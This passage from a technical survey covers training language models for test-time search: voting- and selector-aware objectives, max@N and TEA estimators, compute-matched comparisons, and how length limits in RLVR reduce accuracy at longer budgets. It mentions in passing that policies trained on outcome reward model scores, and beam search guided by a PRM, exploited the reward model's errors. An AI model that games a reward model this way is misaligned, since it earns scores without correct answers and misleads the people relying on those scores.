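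With about 4,000 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, the best value of *B* raised the success rate from 37.4% to 39.5%. Pooling the attempts of five models with different values of *B* raised it to 43.6%. The ordinary model solved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts, so the gain from pooling came partly from the variety among the models.

### Training for a vote

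Training for coverage can prepare a policy badly for a vote, which makes little use of rare right answers. *Compute Aligned Training* derives a separate weight for voting by assuming that the right answer wins if it gets at least *k* of N votes:

N · C(N − 1, *k* − 1) · *p*^(*k*−1) · (1 − *p*)^(N−*k*)

This weight is *N* times the probability that exactly *k* − 1 of the other votes are right, in which case one more right vote decides the result. The table compares the weights for 15 answers when a right answer needs eight votes to win. Under the ordinary objective, every weight is 1.

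| Success rate | Weight for coverage | Weight for voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.0 | below 0.001 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.002 |
| 50% | below 0.001 | 3.1 |
| 80% | below 0.001 | 0.14 |

The two objectives emphasise almost entirely different problems. The number of votes needed also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If they are scattered over many values, 30% of the votes may be enough, and the largest weights then go to harder problems. *Compute Aligned Training* estimates *k* from each group of answers for reinforcement learning and sets it in advance for fine-tuning. Both versions ignore how an update redistributes probability among the wrong answers, which can matter if one of them becomes more likely to outvote the correct answer.

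The measured benefits are small. The fine-tuned Mistral baseline, now trained with worked solutions, scored 21.9% on MATH with one answer and 23.9% with a vote over 64 answers. Training for a vote over 16 raised these scores to 22.4% and 26.2%. Training for a vote over 64 gave 21.4% and 24.9%, so training for 16 did better even when the model was tested with 64. With standard errors of nearly two points, none of these differences is clear.

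In reinforcement learning, standard GRPO scored 11.1% with one answer and 19.2% with a vote over 16 answers. Training for a vote over four gave 10.9% and 23.0%, and training for a vote over eight gave 11.1% and 20.9%. Single-answer accuracy therefore fell by at most 0.2 points, but each model gained only about half a point at the number of votes it was trained for. The largest gain, 3.8 points, came from testing the model trained for four votes with 16.

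### Training with the selector that will be deployed

Training can take a learned selector's mistakes into account. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and an outcome reward model (ORM) of the same size. For each training problem, they drew 32 answers, had the ORM choose one and rewarded the policy if that choice was correct. When it was correct, the update also lowered the probability of any answers that the ORM would have ranked above it. Training can thus adapt the policy to the selector by reducing the kinds of wrong answer that the selector overrates. The reverse approach is to retrain the selector to keep up with a changed policy.

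Their results on MATH cover all four combinations of training and search, using the same ORM throughout. Training raised single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26% and best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Search added 4.8 points both before and after training, so the gains were additive in percentage points. The combined accuracy is also within about half a point of what we would expect with no interaction on the error-rate or log-odds scale. With only 500 test problems, the interaction has a standard error of about four points if the results are treated as unpaired, so the gains could still moderately overlap or reinforce each other. Training improved accuracy at every N from 1 to 32, and a training target of 32 worked best.

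Each training objective mainly improved the kind of search it used. Training with the ORM as the selector improved best-of-32 accuracy with the ORM much more than training with an exact checker did, but it left coverage with 32 answers about the same. Training with the exact checker raised that coverage from 60.0% to 67.0%. Extra coverage is of little use to a selector as weak as the ORM, which picked a right answer on 26.8% of problems when the sample contained one on 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the ORM's scores did poorly, which Chow and colleagues think was because the policy learned to exploit the ORM's errors.

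The coverage gain also depended on the number of answers the model was trained for. When Chow and colleagues trained with the exact checker for 16 answers instead of 32, coverage with 32 answers reached only 58%, slightly below the untrained policy's. The difference is larger than sampling noise would explain, but it may reflect an unstable training run.

Their ORM scores whole solutions, so the experiment doesn't test a process reward model (PRM). A PRM could replace the ORM, because the method needs only the selector's choice and an exact check of that choice. But the gains might not be additive with a PRM, since training has tended to add less under stronger selectors.

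### Graded rewards and larger samples

The same approach works for rewards that are scores instead of right-or-wrong judgments. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that, for any search procedure, the best policy optimises the ordinary KL-penalised objective with a suitably transformed reward. Its transformations for best-of-N improved post-search win rates against the original policy by up to 3% to 8%. These win rates measure preference, not accuracy on mathematics problems.

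With graded rewards, the natural goal is to maximize the expected highest score among N answers, called max@N. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained for max@N on programming tasks, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. They also derived a correction for updates that reuse answers from a slightly older policy, as efficient training usually does. On a set of contest problems, the average score before training was 0.317 with one answer and 0.710 for the best of 128. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reuse of answers raised the single-answer score to 0.401 but lowered the best-of-128 score to 0.701. Training for max@N raised both, to 0.370 and 0.718.

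The new objective turned a small loss at 128 answers into a small gain, but single-answer performance improved less. Search added 0.393 before training and 0.348 after it, so the gains still overlapped. Bagirov and colleagues drew eight answers per problem in training but 128 in testing. They left mathematics to future work because it would need carefully designed graded rewards. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that the estimators of Walder and Karkhanis can overstate how much an answer contributes to the maximum, and proposes an estimator whose scores average zero.

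Sampling is a practical obstacle to all of these methods. Training directly for the best of 128 answers requires at least 128 answers to each problem, and training has to cover many thousands of problems. Li and colleagues reduce this cost with Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), which predicts the best of a large sample from the top scores in a small one. For each prompt, TEA draws *m* answers, 64 by default, and scores them with a reward model. It then takes the top quarter and calculates their lowest score *r*, their mean μ and their standard deviation σ. If the upper part of the score distribution is Gaussian, the expected best of N answers is close to

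μ + *c*σ

where *c* depends only on N and on the fraction kept. It is about 2.7 for the best of 128. TEA then calculates how a change in each answer's probability would affect this prediction. An answer in the top quarter with score *s* gets

(*s* − *r*) + (*c*/2σ) · ((*s* − μ)² − (*r* − μ)²)

and all other answers get zero. In practice, Li and colleagues also set negative values to zero and subtract the group average. The first term favors answers well above the cutoff. The second gives extra weight to exceptionally high scores, because a wider upper tail also improves the best of a large sample. They prove that the systematic error of the gradient estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* but grows only as √(log N), which is why N can be much larger than *m*.

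The TEA experiments are on instruction following, not mathematics, and the same reward model supplied the training reward, chose the best answer and scored the result. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and only 16 answers per prompt in training, TEA scored 0.87 higher than GRPO on the best of 512. With 64 answers in training, it was 1.57 ahead on the best of 128 and 1.71 ahead even with a single answer.

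However, the GRPO in this comparison did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. TEA led the usual version, which does, by 0.13 with one answer and by 0.59 with the best of 128. The growing lead suggests that TEA does make search more valuable, but much of its advantage over the first version came from this standard adjustment. A separate language model used as a judge rated TEA's best-of-128 answer above the usual version's on 54.4% of 250 prompts, which is within noise of an even split.

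Matching the target to the deployed N did not help here either. On the best of 512, training with a target of 128 beat the first version of GRPO by 1.52, while a target of 512 beat it by only 0.46. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small training sample, because a higher target relies more on a few extreme scores.

TEA would not apply directly to mathematics with an exact checker, because rewards of 0 and 1 have no Gaussian tail to extrapolate. It could work with the graded scores of a reward model, but wrong answers that the reward model overrates would also collect among the highest scores. TEA might then raise the best score in a sample without making the chosen answer more likely to be right. One way to guard against this would be to combine TEA with the method of Chow and colleagues, in which an exact check decides the reward for the chosen answer.

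## What comparisons at a fixed inference budget can show

Most of the comparisons so far give every policy the same number of answers. But one policy's answers can take several times as much compute as another's, and a reward model can take as much compute to run as the policy. Comparing systems at a fixed inference budget shows which is most accurate with that much compute. These results help developers with limited compute choose a system, but readers can easily mistake them for evidence that the gains from training and search are additive.

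### Four meanings of "the same budget"

Two systems can have the same budget in at least four senses:

- Equal answers: both draw the same number of answers per problem.
- Equal tokens: both generate the same number of tokens per problem, so a policy that writes longer answers draws fewer of them.
- Equal computation: the budget also covers the reward model that scores the answers.
- Equal total cost: the budget also covers training, spread over all the problems the system will ever answer.

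A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, so T tokens require about 2PT operations. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this rough estimate to compare search methods. A 7-billion-parameter policy that writes a 1,000-token answer performs about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, and a process reward model (PRM) of the same size performs about the same number to score it. Best-of-64 therefore requires about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per problem. A majority vote over 64 answers requires half as many, so a comparison at equal computation should set best-of-64 against a majority vote over 128.

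Counting answers gives the same result as counting operations only under certain conditions. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) lists them for its own experiments: a single model, outputs of similar length, and a selector that uses either negligible compute or the same amount for every method. Training often changes the length of answers, and a large PRM uses substantial compute.

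Suppose that training makes answers four times longer. The tokens for 64 old answers then buy only 16 new ones. If training also doubles the success rate on a problem from 5% to 10%, the trained policy wins at equal answers, with 99.9% coverage against 96.2% for 64 answers each. At equal tokens it loses, with 81.5% against 96.2%. In general, if training raises the success rate from *p* to *p*′ and makes answers *L* times longer, the trained policy has higher coverage at equal tokens only if

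1 − *p*′ < (1 − *p*)^*L*

The number of answers cancels out, so on any one problem the same policy wins at every budget that divides into whole answers for both policies. With *L* = 4, the trained policy wins only if training raises a success rate of 5% to more than 18.5%, or one of 50% to more than 93.75%. This rule holds only for an exact checker. Under a majority vote, extra short answers don't help on a problem where the most common answer is wrong.

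The selector's share of the compute varies widely. One test in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* pairs a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, so scoring an answer once takes more than twice as much compute as writing it. *HSRM* (2026) scores answers from internal states the policy already computed. Its reward model needs roughly 100,000 times fewer operations per answer than a 7-billion-parameter PRM, and it matched that PRM on GSM8K with larger policies.

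When methods are compared at an equal number of answers, an advantage can come partly from extra scoring. *GPRM* (2026) compared best-of-8 with step-level search over eight candidates, using the same policy and PRM. Step-level search averaged 55.0 against 50.0 for best-of-8, but it used 61% more tokens per problem. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) kept the number of starting solutions at 128 and gained two to six points by scoring partial solutions three times instead of once. Even a "budget-matched" comparison may not equalize scoring. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), the term means an equal number of generations, with verifier calls counted separately.

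A token budget also depends on which tokens are counted, because a verifier reads far more than it writes. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a verifier with voting on science questions. With the same budget as the verifier, the vote could use 8 answers if only written tokens were counted, and 19 if all tokens were. Token counts also don't measure waiting time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long answer needed fewer tokens on MATH500 than a vote over shorter ones, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the answers ran in parallel.

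### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot once, while search costs a little on every problem. If a trained policy's single answer is as good as the untrained policy's best-of-64, training pays for itself after

number of problems = training cost / (cost per problem before − cost per problem after)

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula to decide when collecting demonstrations from a larger model is worthwhile. Using the compute figures above, a training run of 10^21 operations saves about 1.78 × 10^15 operations per problem, so it breaks even after about 560,000 problems. If the trained policy's answers are four times longer, the break-even point rises only to about 580,000, because one answer still takes little compute compared with 64 scored ones. If the untrained policy used a vote instead of a PRM, the break-even point doubles from 560,000 to 1.1 million.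 If the trained policy still needs best-of-16 to match the untrained policy's best-of-64, with answers of the original length, the break-even point is about 740,000.

Many training runs are much smaller. *sGPO* (2026) reports that one RLVR run at the 7-billion-parameter scale used 22.3 exaFLOPs, or 2.23 × 10^19 operations. Its own method cut this to 7.3 exaFLOPs, plus 1.6 for measuring in advance how hard each training problem was. The break-even points for these two runs would be about 12,500 and 5,000 problems. However, the formula assumes that training improves single answers enough to match best-of-64, and a short run may not.

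*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used measured running times to estimate how many prompts an image generator must handle before reinforcement learning takes less total GPU time than best-of-16 sampling. Generating one image took 1.75 seconds, while best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent on sampling. With about 2,000 GPU-hours of training, the break-even point was about 267,000 prompts. A newer training method that takes about 90 hours on faster chips would lower it to about 36,000. The result applies only to prompts of the kind used in training, and best-of-16 gave most of the improvement without any training.

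When the two systems are not equally accurate, there is no single break-even point, but a developer can still divide the training compute by the expected number of problems. A training run of 10^21 operations uses as much compute per problem as 357 more scored answers if the system will answer 100,000 problems, and as much as 3.6 more if it will answer 10 million. Training is therefore a much better use of compute for a system that will answer many problems, even if the four accuracies in the comparison do not change. The calculation should also include the compute used to train the reward model.

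### A policy trained under a length limit

RLVR usually limits the length of each answer during training, because long answers take more compute. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, studied what happens when a policy trained this way is later allowed longer answers. They applied GRPO to three models that could already reason at length, using competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. A correct answer finished within the limit earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0, including one cut off at the limit.

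They deliberately set the limits below the length the models usually needed for AIME problems. They trained each model three times under each of two limits and tested it on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. The table gives average accuracy before and after training, first at the training limit and then at the largest limit tested (64k tokens for Qwen and 16k for the others).

| Model | Training limit | Accuracy at training limit | Accuracy at largest limit | Average tokens used at largest limit |
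|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.2% | 27.3k → 5.0k |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8k | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27.3k → 6.2k |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1k | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6.9k → 1.1k |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6.9k → 1.9k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1k | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6.1k → 1.0k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6.1k → 2.0k |

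In all 18 runs, training improved accuracy at the token limit used in training and reduced it at the largest limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this loss of benefit from extra tokens "budget internalization". An evaluation only at the training limit would have shown a large improvement but not the loss at the largest limit.

They examined one run of Qwen with the 8k limit more closely, drawing 16 answers per problem. At 8k tokens, the trained policy scored 50.4% and the base model (the same model before this training) scored 9.2%. At 64k, the trained policy scored 56.5% and the base model 78.8%. Raising the limit added 69.6 points before training and 6.1 after it. If the longer limit replaces search in the four-cell comparison, the interaction is −63.5 points. It is negative on every scale because the trained policy scores higher at 8k and the base model scores higher at 64k. The two models'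 95% confidence intervals do not overlap at either limit.

This result is about allowing longer answers rather than sampling more of them. At the 64k limit, the base model used 27.3k tokens per answer and the policy trained at 8k used 6.2k, so one answer from the base model uses about as many tokens as four from the trained policy. Voting over four short answers might recover some of the loss, but the experiment did not test this. Zavidnyi and colleagues measured coverage with three answers and found the same general pattern, but their comparison gives both policies the same limit per answer. Three of the trained policy's answers would still use fewer tokens on average than one from the base model.

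### Why the limit changes the policy

The likely cause is how training scores unfinished answers. On the DeepScaleR problems, 79% of Qwen's answers were longer than 8k tokens before training, but it solved 77% of the problems when allowed 64k tokens. Even if every answer that fit within 8k was correct, at least 56% of all its answers would have been correct with more room but earned no reward at 8k. In any group with a correct finished answer, GRPO gives an unfinished answer the same negative score as a wrong one, so it lowers the probability of long solutions that work.

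Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part of the 8k training at a time. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on two sets of the model's own correct solutions. One set had solutions that ended naturally within 4k tokens. The other came from longer solutions, which they cut off at 4k before making the model answer.

| Training | AIME at 8k | AIME at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
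| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Easier training problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Harder training problems | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Unfinished answers left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Extra penalty near the limit | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished answers made to end with an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Different correction for answer length | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Weak penalty for leaving the base model | 47.1% | 56.2% |
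| Ten times stronger penalty | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuning on naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on cut-off solutions | 18.5% | 40.4% |

The two fine-tuning results are the most informative. Both used solutions of about the same maximum length, but only the cut-off ones reduced accuracy at 64k. Short solutions are therefore not harmful in themselves, and the effect does not require reinforcement learning. The damage seems to come from teaching the model to stop before its reasoning is complete. (The 83.0% for naturally short solutions is within noise of the base model.)

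Leaving unfinished answers out of the update helped little. Training no longer discouraged them, but only answers short enough to finish could earn a reward. Making the model answer at the length limit gave unfinished answers a chance to earn one too. This almost removed the loss at 64k but also removed the gain at 8k. The stronger penalty for moving away from the base model kept about half of the gain at 8k and reduced the loss at 64k, though by less than making the model answer at the limit did. No version matched both standard GRPO's accuracy at 8k and the base model's at 64k.

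### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

The base model's low score at 8k mostly reflects unfinished answers. In one evaluation, 95% of its AIME answers reached that limit before finishing. Zavidnyi and colleagues therefore ran a control that forced the base model to answer. When its reasoning reached the limit, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of a final answer, then allowed up to 120 more tokens.

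Making the base Qwen model answer raised its accuracy at about 8k tokens from 5.6% to 21.7%, without any training. The policy trained at 8k averaged 50.2%, so this change accounts for roughly a third of the apparent gain from training. For Gemma at about 2k tokens, the same change raised accuracy from 2.8% to 17.8%, slightly above the 15.9% reached by the policy trained at that limit. The trained Gemma policy may therefore have learned little beyond finishing in time. Qwen's additional gain suggests that training also taught it to reach answers in fewer steps.

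The control probably understates what the trained Qwen policy could do at 8k. The policy still left a third of its AIME answers unfinished at this limit, and forcing it to answer might have raised its score too.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried to make the policy trained at 4k reason for longer. They removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens on AIME, but its accuracy at the 64k limit did not change. Stating the token budget in the prompt did not reliably control the length of the models' output. The loss is therefore not just a tendency to stop early that a user could easily override.

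Shorter answers did less harm on other tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen policy trained at 8k scored 76.1% with a 64k limit, compared with 78.3% for the base model, and used less than half as many tokens. On a programming benchmark, it scored within one point of the base model with about a fifth as many tokens. When tokens are expensive, the savings would justify the lower scores.

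All three models are small, and the reinforcement learning experiments used only GRPO and its variants. The main AIME comparison has three runs per condition, but each alternative training method has only one. The study also used limits that most answers exceeded at first. The effect is likely to be much smaller when the training limit rarely cuts off an answer, as the GSM8K result suggests.

### More answers, more checking or longer reasoning

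Even without further training, a fixed inference budget means trading off drawing more answers, checking them more carefully and letting each one run longer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared majority voting with methods in which a model judges or revises its own work, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one method, the model drew eight answers and chose the one it judged best. With the same number of tokens, this method was 2.4 to 14.1 points less accurate than voting across all six settings, though the difference was statistically clear in only three.

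Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had already shown how counting answers can hide this cost. They studied generative verifiers, whose written critiques add to the cost. Let *S* be the number of solutions, *V* the number of critiques per solution and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution. In units of one solution, the cost is

*S*(1 + λ*V*)

The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier wrote 32 critiques of each solution, each up to twice as long as the solution itself, so a checked solution could take as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. The verifier matched majority voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions, which looks efficient if only solutions are counted. When the critiques are counted too, it needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result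 by 3.8%. That improvement is at most about five of the 128 test problems.

Checking became worthwhile once voting had stopped improving, at around 128 solutions. On AIME 2024, the verifier was nearly twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times the computation. With QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, checking needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%. Singhi and colleagues also calculated how to divide a growing budget between solutions and critiques. For a tenfold increase, their fitted curves imply about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

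A longer first attempt can be a better use of tokens than checking afterwards. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) limited Qwen3-4B's first attempt to 4,096 tokens and had it check only the answers that seemed likely to benefit. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 59.0% to 76.3%, with an average of 7,104 tokens per problem. Raising the first attempt's limit to 8,192 tokens, without checking, gave 76.0% with 5,124 tokens. Many of the original failures were unfinished answers, so the gain from checking came largely from the extra tokens available to finish them.

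The configured limit is also a poor measure of how many tokens a system uses. On GSM8K, Dip and colleagues found that doubling the limit slightly reduced the average number of tokens used, from 1,180 to 1,157, because fewer answers needed a separate step to extract a final result. Comparing the two systems by their limits would suggest that the second used twice as many tokens, although it used fewer and was more accurate.

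Letting a single attempt run longer is different from revising repeatedly. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a vote over independent attempts with attempts made one after another, each with access to the previous ones. Independent attempts did better on AIME 2025 with all three models tested. Two years earlier, revision had a narrow advantage on MATH with a model specially trained to revise its answers, so the ranking also depends on training.

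### The same average budget, spent differently

A budget per problem can also be an average, so some problems can get more compute than others. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a small classifier to choose between 1 and 16 answers for each problem, and a majority vote then decided the final answer. With an average budget of two answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.1% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 49.1% when every problem got exactly two.

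The baseline was weak, however. When two answers disagree, a vote has to pick one at random, so a vote over two is no better on average than a single answer. Zhai and colleagues' largest reported improvement, 12.8% in relative terms, comes from an average budget of three. Both systems had that budget, but the classifier used 2.58 answers per problem and the baseline only 2.00, because the fixed options went straight from two answers to four.

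The effect of answer length also depends on how hard the problems are. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped problems by how often Qwen3 models solved them. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest problems, but on those solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, unusually short and unusually long answers were both less accurate. A test set with few problems of medium difficulty could therefore hide a difference between two length limits.

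### Small models with search against larger models

Another common comparison is between a small model with search and a larger model. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. Whether using the smaller model saves computation depends on the search. If all answers have the same length, generating one with the 32-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as generating about 11 with the smaller model. If a 7-billion-parameter PRM scores each of the smaller model's answers, the same computation covers only about three. Best-of-64 with such a PRM would take 20 times as much computation as a single answer from the larger model.

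*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model with search outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH500. The best search method varied with the policy, the PRM and the problem's difficulty, so the result depended on choosing the method well. The result does not imply that search would help the larger model less.

These studies build on *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which compared weighted best-of-N with beam search, a form of step-level search that keeps several partial solutions. The experiments used a PaLM 2 model on MATH, with a PRM trained on completion-based labels. Beam search was better with few answers, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the number grew towards 256. On easy problems, more beam search lowered accuracy, probably because it exploited the PRM's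 errors. Beam search continued to help on harder problems, but no method made much progress on the hardest.

Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-64 with about 16 answers by choosing the search method according to each problem's difficulty. That figure excludes the compute needed to estimate difficulty, which they acknowledge is considerable. It also excludes the compute the PRM uses to score the answers.

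They then asked whether computation is better spent on search or on pretraining a larger model. Pretraining costs about six operations per parameter and token, and inference about two. If the larger model has *M* times as many parameters and *R* is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens used for pretraining, the smaller model can spend

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times its usual inference computation for the same total cost. With *M* = 14, this is about 258 times when *R* = 0.16, 63 times when *R* = 0.79, and only 16 times when *R* = 22. The more a developer expects to use the model, the less search the smaller one can afford, for the same reason that training pays for itself only after enough problems.

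Search tended to do better on easy and medium problems or when *R* was small, and pretraining on hard problems or when *R* was large. The larger model gave only one greedy answer, so the comparison does not show how much it would have gained from search. The exchange rate applies to pretraining with more parameters and may be very different for RLVR, which uses far less compute and leaves the number of parameters unchanged.

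### What a win at a fixed budget supports

If a trained policy with search beats an untrained one at the same budget, the result supports using the trained policy at that budget, with that selector, on similar problems, and a developer often needs to know nothing more.

Comparing trained and untrained policies with search at a fixed inference budget shows which scores higher, but not whether the gains from training and search add. Suppose the trained policy scores 70% with search and the untrained policy 65%. If their single-answer accuracies are 50% and 40%, search adds 20 points to the trained policy and 25 to the untrained one, so the interaction is −5 points. If their single-answer accuracies are 55% and 52%, the gains are 15 and 13 points and the interaction is +2, though the trained policy's lead with search is still 5 points. The interaction also depends on whether search is matched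 by number of answers or by tokens. When the policies' answers differ in length, equal tokens may mean 64 answers for one policy and 16 for the other, and the interactions calculated the two ways can have opposite signs.

The ranking of methods may also change at another budget. It changed for Qwen between 8k and 64k tokens, for beam search as the number of answers grew, and for generative verifiers once voting had levelled off. Coverage curves can also cross as the budget changes. Hübotter and colleagues measured their near-additive result only at a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, and it might differ at a higher limit.

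A win also doesn't prove that training created a new ability. The trained policy can win by finishing on time, by putting its answer in the expected format, or by more often producing an answer that the base model already produced sometimes. An easy way to test the first two explanations is to make the base model answer when it reaches the limit. For Gemma at 2k, this removed the trained policy's advantage entirely.

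### What to report

A study of training and search at a fixed budget should report at least the following:

- Accuracy for all four cells, using the same problems and temperature, and the same selector in both cells with search.
- Results at several budgets, including some well above the training limit, with the number of answers and the length limit varied separately.
- The average number of tokens actually used in each cell, and the share of answers that reached the limit unfinished.
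- The selector's size and the tokens it reads and writes, so that others can recalculate the cost.
- Coverage for both policies, to separate a lack of correct answers from a failure to select them.
- The settings tried for each policy and how the experimenters chose among them.

The last item matters because a carefully tuned system will usually beat one run with default settings. *SETS* (2025) gives a suitable definition of fair tuning, which is to choose the settings that maximize accuracy within each budget. The untrained policy should get the same search over temperatures, selectors and length limits as the trained one.

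Experimenters should choose these settings on problems not used in the final comparison. If 16 settings were equally good, each with an independent standard error of 2.2 points (as for 500 problems at 40% accuracy), the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.9 points better than it is. Testing every setting on the same problems makes the errors similar and reduces this bias, but the bias can still exceed the effect under study if only one policy benefits from it.

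When the selector is a strong language model, it is also useful to measure how accurately it answers without seeing the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) made this measurement for questions about videos. On one benchmark, the verifier was more accurate working alone than choosing among a policy's answers, and it used less compute. In mathematics, too, search could look valuable after training because a selector much stronger than the policy is solving the problems itself.
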